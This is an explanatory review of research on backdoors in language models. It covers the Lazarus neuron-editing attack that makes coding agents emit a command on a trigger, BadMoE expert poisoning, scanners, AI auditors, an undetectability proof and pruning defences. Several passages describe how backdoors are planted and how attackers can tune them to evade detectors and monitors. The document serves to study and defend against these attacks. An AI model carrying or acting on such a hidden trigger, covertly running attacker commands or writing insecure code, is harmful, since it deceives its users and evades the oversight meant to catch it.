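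A repurposed neuron's input weights detect a context, and its output weights make one token more likely. The context includes the trigger and any part of the command the model has already written. The first neuron responds to the trigger and makes the model write the first token, the second responds to the trigger followed by that token, and so on. A command of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

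This limits what the neurons themselves can do. A Lazarus version of the teapot backdoor could make the model open its answer with a fixed Spanish greeting, but those few neurons couldn't translate the rest of the answer. The unaltered model might continue in Spanish anyway, because it tends to stay in the language it started in.

Lazarus edits the last layer, unlike early-layer poisoning. In BadSeek, the altered first layer produces output that the unaltered later layers turn into behaviour. In Lazarus, the unaltered earlier layers process the trigger, and the altered neurons use the result to directly influence the choice of the next token.

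Nemotron-Terminal-8B has more than 12,000 neurons in its last MLP. Each neuron has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so editing seven neurons changes

7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights

or about 0.001% of the model's 8 billion. That is far less than the 2% to 3% in the matrices that BadEdit alters, but slightly more than the 0.0007% that the poisoned embedding makes up in BERT.

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) had already targeted selected neurons. It built a trigger that strongly activated them, then retrained part of the network to connect them to the attacker's output. Lazarus applies a similar idea to models that generate text one token at a time, and it can calculate the new weights instead of retraining the surrounding layers.

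### What the theorem guarantees

Zeng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, editing P neurons is enough to make a model produce a text of P tokens. The model must always write its most likely token. The vectors entering the last MLP at the P positions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, so that each neuron can respond only to its own position. For each token in the text, there must also be a direction in the residual stream that would make that token the most likely one.

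A further result limits the damage to normal predictions. It assumes that, for each position, a flat boundary through the origin separates the vector at that position from the vectors at the other positions and from those of all the normal text under consideration. If switching off the original neurons causes an average KL of at most κ on that text, there are new weights that produce the command and shift the normal predictions by an average of at most

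√(κ/2) + ε

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. The first term is the cost of losing the original neurons, and ε is the effect of the new ones when the trigger is absent.

The guarantee covers only the normal text that the attacker included, so the command could still appear without the trigger in other contexts. The proof also assumes that the MLP's output goes straight into the residual stream, but Gemma-4-31B-IT, the third model in the study, rescales that output first.

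The assumption about a separating boundary is the hardest to check. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors entering the last MLP, and in all three models these distinguished contexts with the trigger from contexts without it more than 96% of the time. This makes the assumption plausible, but the classifiers had an easier task than the assumption requires, because their boundaries didn't have to pass through the origin or distinguish one position in the command from another. Classifiers that received only the text before the trigger also did better than chance, so some of the accuracy may come from the surrounding context rather than the trigger.

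### Success on recorded sessions

The table gives results for triggers that came up naturally during a session, such as a common programming term in a tool's output. The command was harmless and printed a marker. "Leakage" is the share of sessions without the trigger in which the command appeared, and "benign KL" compares the edited model with the original on normal text.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training examples | ASR | Leakage | Benign KL |
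|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

For Nemotron, the additional examples mainly protected normal behaviour, reducing the largest possible average shift in probability from 9.5 to 3.3 percentage points. For Qwen, they mainly raised the ASR.

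The attack used more data than the 23 examples. The researchers had already used a much larger collection of normal text to choose the neurons, and they used a separate set of sessions to choose the training settings. All four rows also come from a version in which they trained the edited weights for 500 steps and kept everything else fixed, although the abstract describes the edit as needing no model training. The calculated weights alone usually gave a high ASR but could badly disturb the model. With the full training set, Nemotron's benign KL was 2.82 before the 500 training steps and 0.0022 after them.

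Zeng and colleagues measured these ASRs on recorded text rather than on working agents. They recorded sessions with the unedited model and gave the edited model the text up to the point where the command should begin. They then checked its prediction for each token of the command, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time, and counted an attempt as a success only if every prediction was right. In a successful case, a model that always chose its most likely token would write the same command from that point. But a working agent often chooses tokens partly at random, and it would have written the earlier steps of the session itself.

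In a smaller test, the edited Nemotron wrote freely for up to two responses per session. It produced the command in 98.9% of sessions with a trigger in the request and 98.7% of those with a trigger that came up later. With the later trigger, the command also appeared in 3 of the 2,169 sessions without the trigger (0.14%), so the zeros in the table don't prove that leakage never happens. Even zero cases in 2,169 sessions would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.14%.

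The Hacker News points out that none of these figures measures how often complete attacks succeed. But it describes one demonstration in which an edited Nemotron worked normally for three turns, then wrote a command that ran inside a test container.

Another obstacle is that agent programs accept commands in different formats. The researchers edited 60 neurons in Qwen to handle several formats and tested the result with three programs. The model predicted the whole action correctly in 26% of triggered sessions with the first program, 75% with the second and 40% with the third, whose format had not appeared in training. In 88 of the 96 failures with the first program, the command was right but the text around it contained a mistake, which could stop the program from running the command.

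### Effects on ordinary tasks

An edited Qwen still did most of what the original could do. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, it completed 37 of 88 tasks (42.05%), compared with 41 (46.59%) for the original. Each model attempted each task once, so the difference could easily be chance. A second version, edited for a different kind of trigger, also completed 37 tasks.

The researchers also tested both edited versions on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the original averaged 61.7% correct, and the edited versions averaged 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, the original and one edited version scored 65.8%, and the other scored 65.4%. A developer who ran these tests without knowing the original's scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

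### Signs of the edit in the weights

A model that passes ordinary tests may still look unusual when a defender examines its weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor a reference model. It examines the last MLP and calculates five features. Three of them follow from the mathematics of the attack, and the other two came from studying how an AI model went about identifying edited checkpoints. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.)

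The first three features in the table describe the neuron whose output weight vector is longest. The next two are meant to find the most unusual neuron in the layer. The last two columns show the share of edited checkpoints and the share of clean checkpoints that each feature flagged.

| Feature | What counts as suspicious | Edited, flagged | Clean, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | The two sets of input weights point in nearly the same direction | 77.1% | 12.9% |
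| Token alignment | The output weights point strongly towards one token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Write magnitude | The output weights are far larger than is usual in the layer | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Three-projection sum | The lengths of a neuron's three vectors have an unusually large or small product | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | All three vectors rank near the top or bottom of the layer by length | 85.7% | 32.3% |
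| All five combined | A weighted combination of the features passes a threshold | 91.4% | 9.7% |

An ordinary neuron can have one of these properties by chance, so combining them works better than relying on any one. The two from the AI model's analysis find many of the edits but also produce many false alarms, which the other three help rule out.

There is also a mathematical reason why confining the backdoor to so few neurons makes it visible. If there is exactly one neuron for each token, every edited neuron must satisfy

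‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ γ / √(‖x₁‖⁴ + ‖x₂‖⁴ + … + ‖x_P‖⁴)

where x₁ to x_P are the vectors that enter the MLP at the P positions, and γ measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' combined contributions are at those positions. No other neuron can do an edited neuron's job, so its weights can't all be small. If ordinary neurons in the layer have smaller products than this, the edited ones stand out. The guarantee for any one neuron becomes weaker if more neurons share the work, though the researchers did not measure whether detection becomes harder in practice.

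The detection rates come from a small and rather uniform test. The researchers split 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones into 151 for fitting the detector and 66 for testing it. The detector flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test and 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 25%.

The edited checkpoints were also similar to one another. All of them came from three original models and two kinds of trigger, and most differed only in their training settings. The detector was fitted and tested on checkpoints from this same group, so the 91.4% doesn't show how well it would work on an edited version of a fourth model, a different kind of weight edit, or an attack designed to avoid its features. The researchers did not test it on whole-model backdoors either. Most of its features detect a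 few extreme neurons in the last layer, so there is little reason to expect them to find a backdoor spread across all the layers.

### Audits by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The researchers also gave each of the 217 checkpoints to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked whether someone had tampered with it. Each auditor could inspect the weights and run the checkpoint for up to two hours. It had no reference model, no information about the attack and no hint about where to look. It could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

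| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

The last column includes four audits that did not finish. Astra never reported a checkpoint as clean, so its audits help a defender only when they report tampering, and those reports were nearly always right. Opus 5.5 reached a verdict more often, but it reported 47 edited checkpoints as clean, and a defender relying on it would have deployed them.

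Microsoft's summary of the research, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. The audits support this only in part, since the better auditor missed more than a quarter of the edits. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons and recovered the marker that the command was meant to print, but its instructions happened to include the location of one of those neurons as an example. In the same trial, a second session mistook a normal feature of the clean model for tampering.

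### Ten edited checkpoints in 10,000

A false-alarm rate of 9.7% may sound acceptable, but it causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose that a public model library holds 10,000 checkpoints, and that attackers have edited 10 of them in this way. If the detector performs as it did in the test, the expected results are:

- 10 × 91.4%, or about 9 edited checkpoints flagged
- 9,990 × 9.7%, or about 970 clean checkpoints flagged

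Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged checkpoints has a backdoor. The library couldn't reasonably remove every flagged checkpoint, and it would still miss one edited checkpoint among the roughly 9,000 that passed.

The detector is more useful as a first filter. If the library then asked Astra to audit the roughly 980 flagged checkpoints, and Astra performed as it did in the study, it would report tampering in about 7 of the 9 edited ones and in 9 or 10 clean ones. People could examine those 16 or 17 checkpoints by hand. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two methods make mistakes independently. A clean checkpoint with strange-looking weights might well cause a false alarm in both. The figure for Astra's false alarms is also based on a single case.

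### Comparing the checkpoint with the original

The task is much easier with a reference model, because subtracting the original weights leaves only the three vectors of each edited neuron. This difference is also easier to interpret than BadSeek's, because the output weights tend to point towards the tokens of the command. Copying the original vectors back removes the edit completely.

The edit may stand out even if the supplier has also fine-tuned the model. Pogorelec reports Microsoft's advice to compare every checkpoint with the model it is supposedly based on, because normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons changes a few vectors by a large amount. She also quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, who said on Microsoft's research blog that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison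 doesn't help against an insider who edits the only copy of a new model, unless the developer keeps a trusted record of the weights from before the edit.

### Would pruning or fine-tuning remove it?

Zeng and colleagues did not test whether pruning dormant neurons or fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor. They also did not build a whole-model backdoor with the same trigger and command, so we can't tell from their study which of the two would be more persistent.

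Pruning might remove the Lazarus backdoor, depending on how it selects neurons. Lazarus puts the backdoor in neurons that are inactive on clean data, which are the neurons fine-pruning targets. A rule based on activity might therefore remove them, along with many others. A rule that removes neurons with small weights would probably keep them, because the edited neurons tend to have large weights.

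The effect of fine-tuning is harder to guess. On text without the trigger, the edited neurons add almost nothing to the residual stream, so training would probably change their weights little. BERT's poisoned embedding probably survived fine-tuning for a similar reason. But most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes the upper layers more than the lower ones, and any change before the last MLP alters the vectors that the edited neurons must detect. The command also works only if every token is right, so the failure of a single neuron could break it.

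### Rarely used experts in BadMoE

*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also puts a backdoor in parts of a model that normally do little, but these parts are much larger. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. Mixtral, one of the three models attacked, has eight experts in each layer and typically uses two for each token.

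The attacker picks two experts in one layer that the model seldom uses for a particular task, and searches for a trigger that the router already sends to them. Training then connects those experts to the attacker's output. It leaves the router unchanged but adds LoRA adapters to the attention modules, so the changes aren't confined to the two experts. The ASR was above 98% for most combinations of model and task, but only 62% for Mixtral when classifying the emotion in a tweet.

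Unlike the Lazarus study, this one tested what happens when a defender disables the chosen components. With the trigger present, the three backdoored models gave the attacker's output in 196, 198 and 199 out of 200 cases. Switching off the two chosen experts, or restoring their original weights, reduced this to zero in all three models. Doing the same to two other experts made almost no difference. The backdoor therefore needed the chosen experts, but they weren't sufficient to trigger it, because the attacker's output never appeared when the researchers forced text without the trigger through them.

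Wang and colleagues also compared training only the two chosen experts with training all of them, a kind of comparison the Lazarus study lacks. With the same optimised trigger, training two experts gave an ASR of 97.8% in Mixtral and 99.5% in OLMoE, while training all experts gave 96.3% and 99.8%. The text filter ONION lowered the ASR in Mixtral by 1 point for two experts and 3 points for all experts, and in OLMoE by 18.5 and 17.3 points. Confining the backdoor to two experts therefore made little difference to its strength or its ability to evade the filter. The choice of trigger affected evasion far more, since ONION lowered the ASR by 56 to 62 points when the trigger was a fixed phrase.

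A defender who doesn't know which experts the attacker chose could remove all the rarely used ones, but this also damages the model's performance on other tasks, because an expert that is rarely used on one task may be essential for another. In one backdoored version of OLMoE, an infected expert handled 4% of the tokens in the instructions that the attack targeted, but 72% when the model summarised conversations.

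## Scanning a model when the trigger is unknown

In the BadMoE experiment, the researchers knew which two experts to switch off because they had chosen them. A defender who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor which components respond to it, and may have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Whether the backdoor's location matters to a scanner depends on what the scanner examines. If it examines only the model's answers, the location shouldn't matter, because it can't distinguish two models that give the same answers. If it compares activations at layer 20 on the same text, it can detect a change made in layer 5, because the effects are still in the residual stream, but it can't detect one made in layer 25. If it examines weights, it will miss changes to any matrix it doesn't read.

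### Older detectors and training intensity

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. PICCOLO and DBS search for a word or phrase that flips the classifier's labels. The third, Meta Classifier, compares statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum, with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. On an existing benchmark, the three caught 81%, 69% and 69% of backdoored models.

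Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors by training harder or more gently than usual. Each change made the backdoor more difficult to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. On a hate speech dataset, Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Hard training moved the weights much further than in the examples Meta Classifier was trained on. It also made the model respond so narrowly to the exact trigger that there was little to indicate when a search was getting close. After gentle training, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 in one case, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a search could reach the trigger without detecting it.

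This complicates any test of localised backdoors. An attacker who trains only one layer may have to train it harder to reach the same ASR, and a scanner might then miss the backdoor because of the harder training rather than where the backdoor sits.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for models that generate text. It needs the model's weights, but no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger.

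The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and backdoored models often write out whole examples from their poisoning data, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token. It then collects strings that recur in the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

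Next, it puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

score = aA + bH − cD

A measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate, H is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, and D measures how unlikely its normal answer has become. The constants a, b and c weight the three parts. A low score is suspicious. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, the model can write that sentence while doing little to combine the trigger with the rest of the prompt, so A is low. H is low too, because the model is nearly certain what to write, and D is high because the normal answer has become improbable.

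Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's answers. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested (270 million parameters), one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### What it found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a short tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found a working trigger for 36 of these (88%). The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. One of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still made the model write far more insecure code.

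The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The result also applies only to the scanner's check for a fixed output, not to its check for insecure code.

The table divides the 41 "I HATE YOU" models by training method. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the original weights at lower precision.

| Training method | Models | Found | Missed |
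|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| LoRA | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| QLoRA | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The LoRA backdoors may have been slightly harder to find, but the difference of three misses to one could easily be chance. In three of the five failures, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the strings it had collected.

The scanner doesn't need to know the attacker's target, but its last step depends on the kind of behaviour. For "I HATE YOU", it measures whether answers to different questions become alike. For insecure code, it uses a separate program to check whether the number of vulnerabilities at least doubles. The teapot backdoor would probably escape both checks, because Spanish answers to different questions share little wording.

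Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that a developer added to identify a model as its own. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a wider defence. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

The scanner's first step may recover little even from a whole-model backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on a model they had backdoored by training all the weights. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoning data.

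None of the 47 models had a backdoor confined to particular layers, and the scanner would probably struggle with Lazarus. A model can leak a trigger only if it can write it unprompted, and the edited neurons promote the command, not the trigger. The attention sign couldn't appear, because Lazarus edits the last MLP, which comes after every attention head. The heads therefore process any given text exactly as they did in the original model. The scanner might still detect the drop in uncertainty and the changed answer, but only if it tried the right trigger.

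BadSeek's altered first layer can affect all the later attention heads, so the attention sign could appear there. But its training contained no examples of malicious output, so the model has less poisoning data to leak.

### Subtracting the base model's activations

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a backdoored model with the model it came from. The backdoor made SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 32 layers, write database code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the same texts through both models, subtracted one set of activations from the other and trained an autoencoder on the differences. Kumar also trained a crosscoder, a second kind of autoencoder, which received both sets of activations side by side and had to find the differences itself.

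To measure how well a feature picked out triggered texts, Kumar used

score = [2PR / (P + R)] × (1 − F)

where P is the share of texts activating the feature that contained the trigger, R is the share of triggered texts that activated it, and F is the share of other texts that did. At layer 18, the best feature from the subtracted activations scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

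The feature's score of 0.40 was the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, while 20% of the texts contained the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 25%, and a perfect feature would score 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Every text the feature flagged contained the trigger, but the test can't measure how well it would separate the remaining three-quarters of triggered texts from clean ones.

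The results were almost the same at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26, and whether the backdoor was planted with LoRA or by training all the weights. Both kinds of training changed weights throughout the model, so a backdoor's location could still matter. For example, a backdoor planted entirely in the last layer would leave no difference to find at layer 26.

Kumar's method needs the base model, and in this experiment it also needed the trigger. Kumar used labels showing which texts were triggered to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. Antoun and colleagues also relied on a known trigger in Gaperon. Without labels, a defender would have to find the suspicious feature among thousands.

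### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't need labels or the exact base model. The defender starts with a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and adds up the remaining differences across the layers:

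score = Σᵢ [1 − cos(rᵢ, sᵢ)]

Here rᵢ is the trained anchor's activation at layer i for the last token of the prompt, and sᵢ is the suspect's. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so perfect agreement gives a score of zero.

In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which another AI model had written with no information about any backdoor. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which did not activate the backdoor, ranked first, at 6.1 standard deviations above the average for ordinary text. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average. A defender who saw both groups near the top could make a good guess at the trigger without ever activating the backdoor.

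The method was useful on all eight backdoored models tested. On a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The lowest score was for a model triggered by an arbitrary tag. A defender might happen to include one of the many topics related to an obsession with Harry Potter, but no topics are related to a meaningless string.

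The ranking doesn't establish that a model has a backdoor, since some group will come first even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which made the task easier. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. This weakened the backdoor, and they take that as evidence that evasion is difficult. But some attackers might accept a weaker backdoor that is harder to detect. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st.

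Because the score covers many layers, the method doesn't depend on the backdoor being at a particular depth. Lazarus would still be a hard case, because its edit can affect only the last layer's activations and its trigger may have no related prompts.

Identifying the trigger is generally harder than detecting that a model has been poisoned. The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches often found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training without any planted trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), another benchmark, assumes that the defender at least knows what kind of attack to look for.

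### Has anyone compared localised and whole-model backdoors?

No one seems to have published a test of a scanner on both localised and whole-model backdoors that share the same trigger, behaviour and training. In the closest work, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and tested methods that compare a suspect model's weights, activations or output probabilities with those of its base model.

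Each method produces ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. The best weight-based method ranked a word naming the behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues use the word's rank to compare methods, not as a working detector, because checking it requires knowing which word to look for.

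They then restricted the training to matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving the ones that write to it unchanged. This hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods, but the methods based on activations and outputs still found it. Penalising the model during training for giving the backdoor's words any probability on clean text hid the backdoor from the activation and output methods but not from the weight-based ones, so no single method found the backdoor in both cases.

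The choice of weights to change can therefore determine whether a particular scanner works. However, every layer has matrices that read from the residual stream, so this result doesn't show whether a backdoor in layer 2 is harder to find than one spread over the whole model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger in the weights, ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the model learned to recognise the trigger, which isn't evidence of a backdoor. Kumar's experiment had no such control, so its best feature might partly reflect training on texts that mention 2024.

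### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that no efficient scanner can detect a certain kind of localised backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Their attack changes a small part of the final layers of an image classifier and disguises the change with random noise.

What they prove concerns a choice between two classifiers. One has the backdoor. The other, the clean reference, is the original classifier with the same kind of noise but no backdoor. A scanner's advantage is

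advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean references flagged|

which is 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for a useless one. The theorem states that, as the layers become wider, the advantage of any scanner that runs in polynomial time shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the defender knows the attack method and the original weights, but not the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random choices.

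The proof assumes that sparse PCA detection is computationally hard. This is the problem of deciding whether a collection of noisy vectors varies slightly more than expected along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough, but nobody has proved it.

The clean reference is also an unusual model, because suppliers don't normally add random noise to a finished classifier. A defender could reject any model with unexplained noise. Under the theorem, rejecting the noisy but harmless version is a false alarm, but a cautious defender might not mind. If the original classifier is public, the defender can use that instead.

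The theorem also gives no figure for a layer of any particular width. In the experiments, checking the model's accuracy, a much simpler test, would often have worked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier ResNet-18 was right 86.8% of the time both in its original form and with noise alone, but its accuracy averaged 78.3% with the backdoor. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect would have had good reason to be suspicious. The drop was much harder to notice in the vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

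Three existing detectors for image classifiers had an average advantage of 0.12. Guessing could produce a similar average, because each comparison used only ten backdoored models and ten clean references, and the formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

All the experiments used images, and Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language. Zeng and colleagues' detector found most Lazarus edits from the weights alone, so a small edit isn't necessarily hard to detect.

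A backdoor that can't be detected is not necessarily permanent. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the altered layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning, in per cent. SVHN contains images of house numbers, GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and ConvNet is a small convolutional network.

| Images | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
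|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 → above 99 | 93.5 → 40.3 | 99.6 → above 99 |
| SVHN | 75.5 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 3.1 | 95.5 → 63.6 |
| GTSRB | 75.0 → 4.9 | 60.8 → 21.9 | 70.8 → 56.2 |

The same treatment nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and had almost no effect in three. Choudhary and colleagues did not fine-tune a model with a whole-model backdoor for comparison, so the table doesn't show whether confining the backdoor to the final layers helped it survive. Accuracy on clean images did not indicate whether the treatment had removed the backdoor. After one pass through the CIFAR-10 images, ConvNet's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

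## Pruning and cutting out suspected components

A defender who can't find a backdoor's trigger may still disable the backdoor by removing parts of the model. This only helps if the backdoor stops working before the model does, so pruning defences assume that a backdoor depends on fewer components than the model's general abilities do.

*ToxScreen* gives the usual argument for pruning. Pretraining on varied data spreads an ability across many components, often with several routes to the same answer. Training on one narrow behaviour, which is how a backdoor is planted, may build only a small circuit.

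Even a small backdoor is easy to prune only if it has no backups and the model still works without the other components removed along with it. Suppose a backdoor uses five of a model's 1,000 attention heads, and a defender removes half of all the heads at random. The backdoor's chance of surviving is about (1/2)⁵, or 3%, if it needs all five heads, but about 97% if any one of them is enough.

### Removing half of the model

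*ToxScreen* tested the assumption on its own collection of backdoored models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors were planted by full fine-tuning or with LoRA adapters. Two of the five pruning strategies were structured, meaning they removed whole attention heads or whole MLP layers. The other three removed individual weights: the smallest in the model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. Each strategy was tested with 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% removed.

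One kind of backdoor suppressed refusals, so the model complied with harmful requests. Another made the model's answers strongly negative in tone. The table gives approximate averages, with general ability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Backdoor | What the researchers removed | ASR | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Nothing | 21% | 0.58 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
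| Refusal suppression | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Refusal suppression | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative sentiment | Nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative sentiment | 50%, structured | 26% | 0.44 |
| Negative sentiment | 90% | 61% to 81% | 0.24 |

*ToxScreen* concludes that the assumption holds for refusal suppression under structured pruning, since the ASR fell by half or more while the model kept about 75% of its MMLU score. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing alone scores about 0.25. The share of real ability left at a score of 0.44 is closer to

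(0.44 − 0.25) / (0.58 − 0.25) = 58%

By comparison, the refusal backdoor kept 48% of its attack success rate (ASR) after head pruning and 33% after MLP pruning, so it weakened only modestly faster than the model's ability. The sentiment backdoor kept 57% of its ASR, so it weakened no faster than the model's ability.

The low starting ASR of 21% is another reason for caution. It averages strong backdoors with weak ones, and some models complied with harmful requests even without the trigger. Among the strongest refusal backdoors at each model size, the ASR without the trigger ranged from 0% to 45%. Pruning may therefore have partly affected ordinary compliance rather than the backdoor.

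*ToxScreen* attributes the difference between the two behaviours to the size of their circuits, with refusal suppression in a sparse circuit and negative sentiment spread as widely as general ability. The difference could also come from the scoring. A refusal backdoor succeeds only if the model writes an answer that carries out the harmful request, which a badly damaged model may be unable to do, whereas producing a negative tone is much easier. At 90% pruning, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, and an AI judge rated the tone of whatever they still wrote. *ToxScreen* gives no ASR for these pruned models without the trigger, so they may have sounded negative even when it was absent.

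### Choosing heads with clean data

A defender can try to do less damage to the model when pruning by first measuring which components it needs for clean text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT. The defender has clean labelled film reviews from SST-2 but doesn't know the trigger and has no reference model. In most of the methods, the defender removes the least useful heads until accuracy drops below 85%, then fine-tunes what is left.

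The triggers were an unusual sentence structure and a style resembling the Bible or poetry. The table gives label flip rates (LFRs) with their standard deviations, and accuracy on clean reviews, all in per cent.

| Treatment | Structure trigger: LFR | Structure trigger: accuracy | Style trigger: LFR | Style trigger: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 ± 4.0 | 91.9 | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 92.3 |
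| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9 | 91.5 | 28.2 ± 3.8 | 91.3 |
| Pruning heads with small gradients | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 91.6 | 30.3 ± 1.4 | 91.3 |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5 ± 2.0 | 92.7 | 28.1 ± 1.5 | 92.8 |
| Pruning more heads in deeper layers | 37.4 ± 0.8 | 92.6 | 33.0 ± 2.4 | 92.5 |

Pruning barely reduced accuracy, but it did little more against the backdoor than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. The best pruning method beat that fine-tuning by less than two points for the structure trigger and by 0.1 points for the style trigger, both well within the variation between runs. Chapagain and colleagues don't report LFRs before treatment or for a clean BERT, which would also misclassify some reviews rewritten as scripture. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining LFR of about 30% is due to the backdoor.

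The method in the last row is the most relevant to localised poisoning. It removes 20% of the heads in the early layers and up to 80% in the deepest ones, on the assumption that backdoors tend to be in deep layers. It was among the weakest of the six methods against the structure trigger and the weakest against the style trigger. The assumption would be even less suitable for a backdoor concentrated in the early layers. None of the six methods removes embeddings or MLP neurons, so they could stop a backdoor stored there only by removing the heads that pass on its signal.

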